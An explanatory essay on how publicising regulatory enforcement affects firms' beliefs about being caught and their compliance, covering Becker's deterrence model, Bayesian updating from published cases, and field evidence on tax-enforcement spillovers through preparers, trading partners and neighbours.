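# How publicised regulatory enforcement affects firms' beliefs about detection and their compliance

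## How is publicising enforcement supposed to make firms comply?

Regulators learn of only some of the violations that firms commit, and they formally punish even fewer. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports that officials in most regulatory programmes respond to the majority of violations they find with warnings, demands for repair and repeat inspections, and prosecute only a small percentage. Because they punish so few violations, agencies publicise penalties in the hope that firms they have never visited will hear of them and comply.

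Enforcement publicity is any public statement by a regulator about its enforcement. It may be aimed at thousands of small workshops or at a handful of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In either case, the detection probability is the true chance that the regulator learns of a given violation, while the perceived detection probability is the chance of detection that a firm's decision-makers believe they face. The firm's conduct, meaning whether it complies or violates, is separate from both. A press release does not by itself change the detection probability, because it adds no inspectors. Managers who read it may still come to think detection is more likely, and the firm may change its conduct whether or not they do.

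### What regulators publish

The most familiar form is the named penalty. Dutch financial supervisors publish a fine as soon as they impose it, before it is final, and name the violator on their website, in a press release and on Twitter, according to bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *A new ‘naming and shaming’ regime for financial markets*. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which polices workplace safety, began issuing press releases about penalties of $40,000 or more. Johnson (2022), in *Regulation by Shaming*, calls this practice an experiment. A signal case is a prominent penalty that a regulator intends other firms in the industry to notice. In one example, a vice president of a Denver electroplating firm let zinc, cadmium and other metals run into the city's sewers for ten years despite 56 warnings. In 2000, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced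 the outcome, a $250,000 fine for the company and twelve months in jail for the executive.

A notice of investigation comes before anyone has established a violation. Regulators use it more warily because the firm may have done nothing wrong. In 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) proposed naming firms under investigation whenever the public interest favoured it. It dropped the idea after objections and kept its older test of "exceptional circumstances", as the law firm A&O Shearman's *FCA policy statement on finalised ENFG for the publication of enforcement measures* (2025) reports. The FCA can still publish an anonymised notice to educate people about the kinds of conduct under investigation or to encourage compliance, according to another law firm, Clyde & Co (2025). News can also get out before any accusation, when a regulator sends a firm a request for information, which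 is a formal demand for documents or answers.

Registers and statistics attract less attention. A register is a list that anyone can search. The EPA's ECHO database, for instance, shows the number of quarters in which inspectors found a given plant out of compliance. Aggregate audit statistics don't identify individual firms. For example, the EPA reported in 2003 that about a quarter of the 6,600 facilities with the largest discharges had been in "significant noncompliance". A manager who reads that figure learns something about how often inspectors find violations and how many other facilities commit them.

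Consumers and investors also read these announcements, and regulators often justify publication as a service to them. However, van Erp (2010), in *Regulatory disclosure of offending companies in the Dutch financial market*, concludes that publication there did little to keep consumers from taking financial risks and served instead to inform companies about enforcement policy.

General deterrence is the effect of punishing one firm on the conduct of other firms, while specific deterrence is the effect on the punished firm's own later conduct. Publicity matters mainly for general deterrence, because a firm that has been fined already knows about it. Some of the research that Thornton and colleagues review suggests that firms make extra effort mainly because of their own experience of inspections, warnings and penalties. If that is right, news about another firm's punishment motivates a firm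 less than an inspection of its own, and the case for publicity rests on reaching many firms at once at low cost.

### Becker's model

Most thinking about deterrence starts from an economist's account of the choice to offend. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. He meant this to cover every kind of violation, tax evasion and white-collar crime as much as burglary. In his notation the expected utility of an offence is

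EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the function that turns money into utility. With probability p the offender keeps Y − f; otherwise the offender keeps all of Y.

For a company the formula simplifies. Assume that the firm is risk-neutral, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing 50 million is as bad as a certain loss of 5 million. Write g for what it gains by violating rather than complying, and split the punishment into two parts: F, the legal penalty, and R, the reputational sanction, which is the cost that workers, customers, investors or the public impose on a firm named as a violator. The firm then violates if

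g > p(F + R)

The right-hand side is the expected sanction, the probability that the regulator catches and punishes the firm multiplied by the total cost of punishment.

The probability p combines the chance of detection with the chance of punishment after detection. If a firm believes it has a 50 percent chance of being detected and a 20 percent chance of being penalised once detected, its p is 0.10. The regulator's reputation, meaning what firms believe about its ability and willingness to detect and punish, affects both factors. An agency that is good at detecting violations but reluctant to punish them may therefore fail to deter firms.

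Becker's p can be a fact or a belief. When he calculates what enforcement costs, p is the actual share of offences that end in conviction. When he turns to the offender's decision, p is the probability that the offender weighs, and he says explicitly that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge. The inequality above therefore has to use the perceived probability, which may be much higher or lower than the actual one.

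That gap makes publicity attractive to regulators. Raising the real p takes more investigators and more court time. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, society could save most of this money by catching very few of them and fining those few very heavily, since only the product of p and f affects their choices. (Offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in p than to an equal percentage rise in f, while those who dislike risk respond more to the rise in f.) Announcing cases is another way to save, since it may raise the p that firms believe in while the inspection budget stays flat. Johnson lists low cost among an agency's reasons for doing it.

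### A worked example

A hypothetical firm would gain 10 million by violating a rule and would face a legal penalty of 50 million if the regulator caught and punished it. At first, the firm expects no reputational loss and estimates p at 0.10. The first row of the table shows this starting point, and the other rows show what might change after the regulator publicises a case against a competitor. Amounts of money are in millions.

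| What the firm now believes | p | F | R | Expected sanction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any publicity | 0.10 | 50 | 0 | 5 | Violates |
| Punishment is much likelier | 0.25 | 50 | 0 | 12.5 | Complies |
| The regulator will name it | 0.10 | 50 | 60 | 11 | Complies |
| Punishment is somewhat likelier | 0.18 | 50 | 0 | 9 | Violates |
| A little of both | 0.15 | 50 | 20 | 10.5 | Complies |

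An observer who sees only conduct cannot tell the second row from the third, because in both the firm stops violating after the announcement. In the third row, however, managers think detection is as unlikely as before and have learned only that being caught would hurt more. Better compliance alone therefore does not show that beliefs about detection changed. The fourth row shows that those beliefs can also change without improving compliance. The managers' estimate has nearly doubled, but the firm still violates because, with no reputational sanction, p must exceed 0.20 before complying is worthwhile. A survey of managers would show the change in beliefs, but an inspector would find no improvement in compliance.

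The table omits the true detection probability. It could be 0.02 or 0.40 in every row and the decisions would be the same, at least until the firm corrects its estimate from experience.

Learning about the legal penalty could also make the firm comply. If the announcement showed that fines exceed 100 million, the firm would comply at p = 0.10 even if it weren't worried about its reputation. Some employers may not know that they could be fined at all, and Johnson cites this as one of the information gaps that give regulators an economic reason to publicise enforcement.

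Different kinds of publicity affect different terms. An anonymised notice or an aggregate statistic can change what firms believe about p, but it doesn't show them a competitor being named in the press. A named penalty can change p, F and R together, which makes it powerful but hard to interpret. The formula no longer applies if the regulator names firms under investigation, because firms then suffer the reputational loss before any finding, even if they are innocent. The expected cost becomes qR + pF, where q is the chance that the regulator names the firm, and q may be much larger than p.

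### Routes that need no change in the odds

Publicity can improve compliance through reputational sanctions even if firms' perceived probability of detection doesn't change. Johnson (2020), in the original *Regulation by Shaming* article, favours this explanation for OSHA's results, since employers near a publicised violator seemed to improve to avoid costly responses from their workers. van Erp (2012), in *Naming and Shaming in Regulatory Enforcement*, distinguishes the fear of reputational sanctions from the fear of public disapproval and shame, which can trouble managers even if their firm would lose no customers. She adds that disclosure can make firms more aware of the duties that come with a good reputation.

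Publicity can also show firms what a rule requires. A statute may require "adequate" controls, and a firm may learn what that means only when it reads that a competitor's controls fell short. The FCA's anonymised notices have this educational purpose. *Naming without shaming* (van Erp, 2011) reports that Dutch regulators published named sanctions as technical guidance, with no intention to shame. A firm that starts complying for this reason had been breaking the rule unknowingly, and its estimate of the chance of being caught need not have changed.

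Thornton and colleagues add two more routes. News of a penalty can serve as a reminder. On this view, most firms mean to comply, but their routines decay, and a headline about another company prompts a manager to check. News can also reassure. A firm that has paid for compliance worries that competitors who spend less and pollute more are going unpunished, and a published penalty is evidence that they are not. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would comply if the authorities caught and punished the 5 percent. Reassurance is aimed at that 75 percent and maintains compliance that already exists, so a study that looks only for improvement will miss its effect.

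In a survey of 233 American facilities, 63 percent of respondents said they had acted in response to news of penalties elsewhere. But respondents who knew of more cases did not see a clearly higher risk of detection.

### Where companies depart from the model

The inequality describes a single decision-maker who knows the rules and breaks them on purpose. The Denver vice president fits this description well enough, but many violators do not.

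The person who reads the regulator's press releases, often a compliance officer, may have no authority over a plant manager who is cutting corners, so publicity can fully persuade the officer without changing what happens in the plant. The gain g also goes to the firm, while a jail sentence or a lost job falls on a person. Firms also may not know the rules. In a survey of American environmental lawyers that Thornton and colleagues cite, respondents ranked the number, complexity and changeability of regulations far ahead of the cost of compliance as the chief cause of violations.

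The most important assumption is that firms break the rules deliberately. At a Kentucky chemical plant in 1995, fuming sulphuric acid ate through cast-iron piping that the company had failed to inspect. About 24,000 gallons of acid solution escaped, and a thousand residents had to leave their homes. It seems unlikely that anyone there compared g with p(F + R) and decided to let the acid leak.

Becker's reasoning can cover such cases too if the firm chooses how much care to take. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm sees a 10 percent chance that some unit will slip into violation this year, and that an audit costing 0.5 million would cut the chance to 4 percent. If the expected sanction for a violation is 5 million, the audit saves 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 million and the firm skips it. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the expected sanction becomes 12.5 million, so the audit saves 0.75 million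 and the firm buys it. Fear of detection can therefore improve the conduct of firms that never meant to break a rule. But the reminder works here too, with p still at 0.10. If a competitor's accident persuades the managers that their own chance of a slip is really 20 percent, the audit saves 0.16 × 5 = 0.8 million, and the firm buys it because the managers have changed their belief about their own plant.

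The view of firms as "amoral calculators", a phrase that Thornton and colleagues take from earlier work by Kagan and Scholz, also predicts less compliance than studies repeatedly find where enforcement is weak. Some of the extra compliance may come from a sense of duty. Some may come from what Thornton and colleagues call implicit general deterrence, in which managers assume that a rule is backed by penalties, much as a motorist in an unfamiliar city obeys the speed limit without having heard of anyone getting a ticket. Such a firm already perceives a high risk before the regulator publishes anything, so news of one more case can raise it only a little. But this assumption takes time to form. Thornton and colleagues interviewed American firms after more than a quarter of a century of serious environmental enforcement, and they acknowledge that news of penalties may have a much greater effect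 in the early years of a regulatory programme.

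## How much should one published case change a firm's estimate of being caught?

A manager who reads that the regulator has fined a competitor already has some idea of how risky it is to break the rule. Bayesian updating is the standard account of how to combine that belief with the news. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, meaning its beliefs before the news, and revises it as far as the evidence warrants. This account describes what a careful reader would conclude, so surveys and experiments are needed to find out what managers actually conclude.

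### Counting catches and misses

The beta-binomial model is the simplest version. It treats a firm's belief about the chance of being caught as a tally of violations, some of which the regulator caught and some of which it missed. The tally can come from real experience, or from a hunch that the firm trusts about as much. A firm with the prior Beta(1, 9) reasons as if it had seen ten violations, of which the regulator caught one and missed nine, so its estimate is 1/10, or 10 percent. New evidence joins the tally. If the firm learns of N more violations, of which the regulator caught k, its new estimate is

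(1 + k) / (10 + N)

Suppose for now that every catch ends in a published penalty, and that the firm has just read about one. It knows that k is 1, but to estimate its chance of being caught it also needs N, the number of violations that took place, which isn't in the press release. The middle column of the table shows how much the estimate depends on the firm's guess at N.

| Violations the firm thinks took place | Estimate if the regulator caught one | Estimate if the regulator caught none |
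|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/11 (18%) | 1/11 (9%) |
| 5 | 2/15 (13%) | 1/15 (7%) |
| 10 | 2/20 (10%) | 1/20 (5%) |
| 20 | 2/30 (7%) | 1/30 (3%) |

If the firm thinks its competitor was the only violator, it adds one catch and no misses, and its estimate nearly doubles from 10 percent. If it thinks there were ten violations, one catch is what it expected, and the estimate doesn't change. If it thinks there were twenty, the estimate falls. A published case raises the estimate only when k/N, the number of violations caught divided by the number the firm thinks occurred, is higher than the firm's prior estimate. The announcement reports k but not N, so two firms with the same prior can both reason correctly from it and still revise their estimates in opposite directions.

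Even the largest rise in the table is modest. The hypothetical firm in the earlier worked example would comply only if p exceeded 0.20. At 18 percent it still violates, even if punishment always follows detection. A second case that it also took for an only violation would bring the estimate to 3/12, or 25 percent, and the firm would comply. (A firm whose prior rests on hundreds of observations would hardly move at all, which matters for firms that already hold precise estimates.)

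The estimate in the right-hand column falls from 10 to 7 percent, but the announcement may still have raised it. If the firm already knew that twenty competitors were breaking the rule, its estimate would have been 3 percent without news of any penalties, and the published case doubles that. The announcement itself lowers the estimate only if the firm learns from it how common the violation is, as might happen when a regulator penalises one company for what it calls an industry-wide practice.

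Firms also learn about the chance of being caught when no enforcement happens. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a theoretical paper on what firms learn when an expected audit does not happen, cites a model by Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024) in which a fraudster who goes undetected thinks less of the monitor and commits more fraud. In their model, more intensive monitoring can lead the fraudster to discover sooner that the monitor is ineffective.

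### Guessing the denominator

A firm that does not know N can use the case to help estimate it. Suppose the firm initially thought it equally likely that the industry had one violation or twenty. Under its Beta(1, 9) prior, the chance of seeing exactly one catch is 10 percent if there was one violation and 22 percent if there were twenty. The published case therefore makes twenty violations more than twice as likely as one. Weighting the two estimates in the table accordingly gives a 10.2 percent chance of being caught, up from the firm's initial 10 percent. The change is small because the case is evidence both that the regulator catches violators, which raises the estimate, and that violations are common, which lowers it.

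Outside estimates of the total number of violations are rare because undetected violations are hard to count. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, produced one for large American companies by studying the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made frauds that had begun earlier more likely to surface. Comparing detection with and without that scrutiny suggests that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The undetected share could be larger, since the extra scrutiny presumably missed some frauds too. A manager who accepted the one-third figure and read about one fraud would assume that three had occurred, and would raise a prior estimate of 10 percent to 2/13, or 15 percent. Few other kinds of violation have had a similar event that exposed undetected cases.

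The same arithmetic limits what publicity can do across a whole industry. In *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart (2022) model two periods in which one potential offender acts and another watches before deciding whether to offend. The watcher has a beta prior whose mean equals the true chance of being caught. If that chance is 10 percent and the prior is Beta(1, 9), one watcher in ten sees a violator caught and raises the estimate to 2/11, while nine in ten see a violator escape and lower it to 1/11. The average estimate is still 10 percent. A watcher who sees a punishment is less likely to offend than one who sees an escape, but the total number of offences need not fall. In the paper's worked example, where the gains from offending are uniformly distributed, the offence rate does not change.

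Full information raises the average estimate only when firms' initial estimates are too low. If the true chance of being caught were 30 percent, the same watching firms would estimate it at only 11.8 percent on average after one observation each.

Miceli and colleagues also consider a watcher who hears only about punishments, and they give regulatory violations by other firms as an example. When this watcher hears nothing, she can't tell whether another firm complied or got away with a violation, so she lowers her estimate of the chance of being caught less than she would if she had seen a violation go unpunished. Miceli and colleagues conclude that authorities may deter more by publishing punishments and concealing the violations that went unpunished.

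That conclusion seems to rest on an error, at least in the March 2022 version. Suppose 1,000 firms each watch one competitor and initially put the chance of being caught at 10 percent. If half of the competitors violate and the regulator catches a tenth of those, 50 firms hear of a punishment and raise their estimate to 18.2 percent. The other 950 hear nothing and lower theirs to 9.6 percent. The average is still 10 percent, and if the gains from violating are evenly spread, the offence rate does not change. The formula used by Miceli and colleagues gives a higher average, 10.2 percent, because it leaves the estimates of firms watching the 500 compliant competitors unchanged. But the model assumes that those firms cannot know their competitor complied. Concealing undetected violations would raise the average estimate among firms that forget to allow for them, but careful Bayesians do allow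 for them.

Some managers surely do forget. Miceli and colleagues mention the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A manager who relied on it would raise the estimate in every row of the table, because a vivid penalty is easier to recall than twenty quiet violations. As a Bayesian's tally grows, each further case changes the estimate less, whereas a new headline can still sharply raise the estimate of a manager who relies on availability, however many came before it.

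### What the simple model leaves out

So far we have assumed that every catch is published and that every case counts equally. Neither assumption is realistic, and a careful reader would want to know several things that are missing from the tally.

Regulators choose which cases to pursue and which to publish. *The road not taken*, a study of enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argues that a rational agency will pursue the most egregious cases with the strongest evidence and in effect condone the rest. If so, a manager considering a subtle violation should learn little from the punishment of a blatant one. The Denver electroplating firm, for instance, had received 56 warnings over ten years. Someone who read about the warnings as well as the fine and the jail term might reasonably conclude that the authorities detect metals in the sewer quite early but are very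 slow to punish. That reader would raise their estimate of the chance of detection and lower their estimate of the chance of punishment after detection, so p, which combines the two, could rise or fall.

Selective publication can also leave some catches out of the numerator. Suppose the regulator issues a press release for only one catch in four, and the firm knows this. One headline then stands for four catches. With twenty violations, the estimate becomes 5/30, or 17 percent, instead of the simple model's 7 percent. A fixed publication rule, such as OSHA's $40,000 threshold, makes this correction easier because readers at least know which penalties would not be announced. It also guards against mistaking more publicity for more detection. When an agency starts issuing press releases for penalties it used to impose quietly, the number of headlines rises even though inspectors are catching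 no more violators than before.

How much a published case should count also depends on how closely the punished firm resembles the one reading about it, because some violators are much easier to catch than others. Suppose the regulator catches 18 percent of violations in one half of an industry and 2 percent in the other. If both halves violate equally often, the average is 10 percent, but nine out of ten published cases will come from the half that is easy to catch. A firm in the other half that added those cases to its own tally would badly overestimate its risk. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, makes the same point about street crime. He argues that if the true probability of arrest varies a great deal from person to person, people can infer little about their own chances from what happens to others and should give most weight to their own records.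 The model can roughly account for this by counting a case as a fraction of an observation. Adding half a catch to Beta(1, 9) gives an estimate of 1.5/10.5, or 14 percent, compared with 18 percent for a full catch.

How the regulator found a violation is often more informative than the fact that it did. If an inspection turned it up by chance, the relevance to another firm depends on how often inspectors visit firms like it. If a victim complained, such as an injured worker, the case is evidence about violations that hurt someone who notices, but not about the chance that anybody will spot a falsified record. If the company reported itself, the case may show only that it decided to come forward, and a firm that intends to keep quiet has no reason to treat it as evidence that it would be caught.

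Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators did much of the detecting, and that detection did not rely on investors, the SEC and auditors, as might be expected. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to earn a monetary reward.

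When a published case began with an employee's report, a firm should focus less on the regulator's budget and more on how many of its own people know about its violation. If each of them has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that somebody reports is about 5 percent with five people and about 39 percent with fifty. Such a case should therefore worry a firm whose violation needs the cooperation of a whole department far more than one where only a few executives know.

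Finally, a case takes up investigators who might otherwise have looked at something else. In the mid-2000s, many American companies were found to have backdated stock options by choosing a past date with a low share price as the grant date. Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard (2013), in *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC*, found that the SEC shifted its investigations significantly towards backdating and away from other accounting issues. A company that had backdated its options therefore had good reason to raise its estimate of being caught when it read about those cases, while one that was inflating its revenue had some reason to lower its estimate. The study examined the SEC's choices and the stock market's reactions, so it shows that firms had an opportunity to exploit the shift, but not whether any did.

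This effect depends on the agency's budget staying fixed. If a scandal brings the agency more money and staff, the same burst of cases could mean a higher risk of being caught for every kind of violation, and outsiders may have trouble telling whether the budget has grown.

### Beliefs that feed on each other

The models above describe one observer responding to one piece of news. Sah (1991), in *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, models a whole society learning this way. Most economic models after Becker's had assumed that everyone had the same, correct estimate of the probability of punishment. Sah instead assumes that people have limited information and base their estimates on what they happen to see. As Lochner describes the model, they see how many people around them commit crimes and how many of those are arrested. Unlike a manager who learns of violations only from press releases,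 they can therefore calculate the share of offenders who are arrested, though only from a small, local sample.

Sah uses these assumptions to derive equations that link past crime rates to present choices. In this model, two groups in similar economic circumstances can have different crime rates because their members grew up seeing different things, and crime can spill over from one group to another. Beliefs also lag behind enforcement, so according to Lochner, offenders in such a model respond to a rise in arrest rates only after a delay, and even a temporary rise can affect crime for a long time.

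A limited enforcement budget can make this feedback stronger. Suppose an agency can handle ten cases a year. It catches 20 percent of violators when there are 50 and 10 percent when there are 100. If violations double for some unrelated reason, people see more of their acquaintances go uncaught, lower their estimates and violate more, and the low estimates become accurate. Publishing all ten cases every year would not reveal this change, because the number of cases stays the same while the detection probability halves.

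Lochner objects that Sah considers only information from other people, not the individual's own record. This objection looks overstated, because the abstract of the working-paper version, Sah (1990), lists the self alongside acquaintances as a main source of information. How much weight to give one's own history still matters for companies, because a firm that has got through several inspections has stronger evidence than any headline about a competitor could provide.

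Sah explains how mistaken beliefs arise, and Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992), in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, examine what such mistakes imply for fines. Becker's case for rare but very heavy fines assumes that people know their probability of being caught. Bebchuk and Kaplow show that if people misjudge it, the highest possible fine may not be the best policy, even when everyone is risk-neutral.

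A large fine magnifies the effect of errors about the chance of being caught. Suppose one policy catches 10 percent of violators and fines them 50 million, while another catches 1 percent and fines them 500 million. Both carry an expected sanction of 5 million. If managers misjudge the probability by up to one percentage point in either direction, they will put the expected sanction between 4.5 and 5.5 million under the first policy, and between zero and 10 million under the second. Some firms will then commit violations the law is meant to deter, while others will give up activities whose benefits exceed the harm. Catching more violators and fining them less narrows the spread, which can be worth the extra cost of enforcement. This example assumes that errors stay the same size in percentage points as the probability falls. If managers were always wrong by a tenth of the true probability,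 both policies would produce the same spread.

A companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, also weakens Becker's argument for maximal fines. It assumes that some people are harder to catch than others. The argument is then guaranteed to hold only if the authority knows, before it spends anything on investigating, how hard a given person will be to catch. If the authority finds out only afterwards, or never, the best sanction may again be less than the maximum.

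Neither result depends on how people formed their beliefs, and Miceli and colleagues point out that Bebchuk and Kaplow do not model how mistaken perceptions form or change. Combining their argument with the updating model shows that publicity has the most influence when fines are large. A headline that raises a firm's estimate by one percentage point adds 0.5 million to the expected sanction when the fine is 50 million, and 5 million when the fine is 500 million. An agency that catches few violators and fines them heavily therefore depends more than others on how firms interpret its announcements, and its few cases give firms little evidence of the true detection rate.

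## How does news of enforcement reach other firms?

A penalty can change another firm's estimate of its own chance of being caught only if someone at that firm hears about it, and regulators can't assume that anyone will. In the survey by Thornton and colleagues, fewer than half of the managers recognised the signal case from their own industry.

Some managers read the regulator's own releases. Others see the case in a newspaper or trade journal, if one covers it, or hear about it from customers and suppliers. Lawyers and tax advisers pass news to their clients, as A&O Shearman and Clyde & Co did when they wrote about the FCA's rules on naming firms. An employee who leaves a penalised firm can tell the next employer how the inspectors found the violation, which a press release may leave out.

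Some of these channels draw on official publicity, but news can also spread by word of mouth without it. A press release adds little if most firms would have heard the news anyway. The best evidence on word of mouth comes from tax, because tax authorities' files show who prepares a firm's returns, whom it trades with and where it is located. Tax authorities also don't usually announce their audits and visits, so when other firms respond to one, the news has probably travelled privately.

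### Through a shared tax preparer

Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2020), in *Heard it through the grapevine*, ran an experiment with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. American employers withhold tax from wages and deposit it with the IRS, which uses an algorithm to flag those that seem to be falling behind. The experiment covered 12,172 flagged employers whose risk was not quite high enough for a routine visit. Half of them had 14 employees or fewer. The experiment randomly assigned 4,209 employers to a visit from a revenue officer, 4,069 to a letter and 3,894 to no contact. The letter stated that the firm's deposits had fallen and explained the firm's duties and the possible penalties. The officers covered much the same points in person. Firms that the algorithm flagged again the next quarter got a second visit or letter.

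In the quarter after the visit, visited firms paid an average of $3,686 more than firms in the control group. A year after the visit, they were still paying $1,652 more per quarter. Letters raised the share of firms that paid anything by three percentage points, but that effect was gone by the following quarter. They did not raise average payments.

Boning and colleagues then looked at employers that had the same individual tax preparer as a flagged firm, about 23 for each flagged firm. These employers may be unusual, since some preparers attract clients in trouble, so the researchers compared only employers whose preparers had the same number of other flagged clients. Within each such group, it was random whose fellow clients got a visit. The table shows the totals over four quarters.

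| | Visit | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax from the contacted firm | $10,233 | $322 (not statistically significant) |
| Extra tax from each other client of its preparer | $537 | $281 (not statistically significant) |
| Extra tax from all those clients together | $12,258 | $6,417 (not statistically significant) |
| Cost to the IRS | $220 | $4 |

Each of the preparer's other clients responded only about 5 percent as strongly as the visited firm, but there were so many of them that together they paid 1.2 times as much extra tax as that firm. That total is uncertain, with the standard error implying a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly $1,100 to $23,400. The effect became clear only in the fourth quarter after the visit, which is consistent with clients seldom speaking to their preparer.

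Boning and colleagues conclude that letters had no measurable network effects. This holds for the amount of tax paid, although one secondary measure rose slightly in the fourth quarter. But the estimated network effect of letters is about half that of visits, and both estimates are too imprecise to show that news of a visit travels further than news of a letter. The difference in direct effects is much clearer. Letters barely affected the firms that received them, so those firms may have had little worth mentioning to their preparers.

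The experiment measured payments but not beliefs. Preparers may have told clients that revenue officers were making visits, and the clients may have concluded that detection was more likely. Or the preparers may have become more careful with everyone's returns, which would have changed firms' compliance even if their managers' beliefs about detection stayed the same. The design also can't detect an effect on employers in general, because such an effect would have reached the control group too.

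An adviser is in one respect a better source than a headline, because a tax preparer may know how many clients are in violation as well as how many the IRS has caught. Suppose six of a preparer's clients are behind on their deposits and the IRS has visited one. On learning this, a firm with the Beta(1, 9) prior used earlier would raise its estimated probability of detection from 10 percent to 2/16, or 12.5 percent. But an adviser who sells compliance work has a reason to dwell on the visit and leave out the other five clients.

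### Through a trading partner

Researchers can use Uganda's value-added tax (VAT) reports to see which of two trading firms reacts when only one of them gets a warning, because the seller and the buyer each report every sale between registered firms. If the seller reports less than the buyer, the government loses tax. At the time of the experiment, the Uganda Revenue Authority compared the two reports only during audits, so firms had little reason to expect anyone to notice a gap.

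Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, selected 1,235 pairs of firms with such gaps, with no firm in more than one pair. In early 2018 the authority wrote to only the seller in some pairs, only the buyer in others, both firms in a third group, and neither in the remaining 40 percent. The letters announced a new method of finding discrepancies, listed up to three from the pair's returns, and warned of fines and prosecution.

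Firms in the pairs that got letters corrected 23.8 percent of the listed discrepancies, compared with 1.6 percent in the control group, an increase that Almunia and colleagues describe as fourteen-fold. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when they had received nothing themselves:

| Who received the letter | Corrected by the seller | Corrected by the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.4% | 0.1% |
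| Buyer only | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| Seller only | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Both | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The second row is good evidence that firms talk to each other about enforcement, since it's hard to see how else those sellers would have known. Judging by the sellers' corrections, a warning that came through the buyer had about a third of the effect of one sent directly.

However, these sellers learned that the authority had spotted a gap in their own dealings, not that another firm had been punished. This is closer to a forwarded warning than to general deterrence. The buyers also had a motive to forward it. Among buyers who contacted the authority when only they had received a letter, 79 percent blamed the trading partner. A Chilean experiment by Pomeranz (2015) also needs careful interpretation. Boning and colleagues report that audit threats there raised the VAT declarations of the threatened firms'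 suppliers but not of their clients. They attribute this to how VAT works, because a firm under scrutiny wants its suppliers' records to match its own, and do not treat it as evidence that news spreads by word of mouth.

Sellers in Uganda also corrected discrepancies with buyers whom the letters never mentioned, which is better evidence that they revised their general view of detection. They corrected 3.2 percent of these discrepancies, compared with 0.4 percent in the control group. Most of the increase came from pairs in which both firms had received letters. Almunia and colleagues suggest that a firm whose partner had also received a letter would infer that cross-checking was widespread. If so, a public announcement might have a similar effect, because every reader knows that other firms have seen it. But the result for those pairs is only weakly significant, and the researchers inferred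 the change in beliefs from the corrections.

The firms also changed their conduct less than the corrections suggest. Sellers reported $512 a month more in sales to other registered firms, but $309 less in sales to final consumers, which the authority can't cross-check. The average seller's VAT bill rose by only $13 a month. Many sellers seem to have learned which kind of misreporting the authority could now detect, and to have kept misreporting in ways it couldn't.

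### From the firm next door

In South Africa, news of audits seems to travel mainly between neighbours. Lediga, Riedel and Strohmaier (2020), in *Tax Enforcement Spillovers*, used 3.73 million corporate tax returns for 2009 to 2015 and left out every firm that had itself been audited in that period. Within each municipality and year, they compared firms that had a recently audited neighbour with firms that did not. Each additional audit within 100 metres raised a firm's reported tax by about 0.7 percent, and the effect fell steeply with distance. Among firms that had exactly one neighbour audited in the whole period, the increase was 5.8 percent and lasted about two years.

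The tax authority did not select audits at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. The comparison would be misleading if the authority had targeted very small areas where reported tax was about to rise anyway, but Lediga and colleagues think this is very unlikely.

Audits that found nothing more to pay drove the effect. That counts against a purely commercial explanation, in which a large bill for a competitor or supplier changes the market for nearby firms, because audits that ended in a bill should then have had the bigger effect. Lediga and colleagues suggest that owners may tell neighbours about an audit they passed and keep quiet about one that exposed them as evaders. Neighbours would then learn that auditors are active in the area, and might raise their estimate of the chance of detection. Alternatively, neighbours may hear about every audit but respond only when the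 audited firm turns out to be honest, because they want to do what other firms do. In that case, their estimate need not have changed.

The same team also studied registration, a different part of the tax system. In *What You Do (Not) Get When Expanding the Net*, Lediga, Riedel and Strohmaier (2025) report that firms complied better with registration deadlines in areas where the tax authority had forced many others to register.

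Boning and colleagues, by contrast, found no strong evidence of spillovers between neighbours. The two results may be compatible, because an American postcode in their data held an average of 659 other employers, most of them presumably much more than 100 metres away. They also looked at firms on the same short stretch of a postal route, but each flagged firm had only about three such neighbours, too few for a precise estimate. Lediga and colleagues' finding that proximity mattered more than a shared tax adviser is harder to reconcile with Boning and colleagues' results. The reason may be a difference in who deals with the tax authority in each country, or the difference between an audit of corporate tax and a visit about late deposits.

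The size of the spillover varies too. In South Africa it was 6.5 percent of what the audits raised directly, compared with 120 percent for the American visits. A regulator couldn't safely use either number to estimate how far news of its own cases spreads by word of mouth.

### When the local newspaper closes

Newspapers report penalties, and their reporters also uncover violations, including some of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. When a town's newspaper closes, local firms may therefore hear about fewer penalties and be less likely to be caught.

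In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied the local facilities of listed American companies before and after a local newspaper closed. They found that recorded violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15 percent after the closures, and concluded that the local press had been an effective monitor.

Those figures probably understate how much conduct worsened, because they count only violations that an agency found and penalised. If detection fell, that would hide part of the increase it caused. Suppose a region has 1,000 violations a year and agencies catch 30 percent, so 300 are recorded. After the closure, 303 are recorded. If agencies still catch 30 percent, there are now 1,010 violations. If they catch only 27 percent because no reporter is tipping them off, there are about 1,120.

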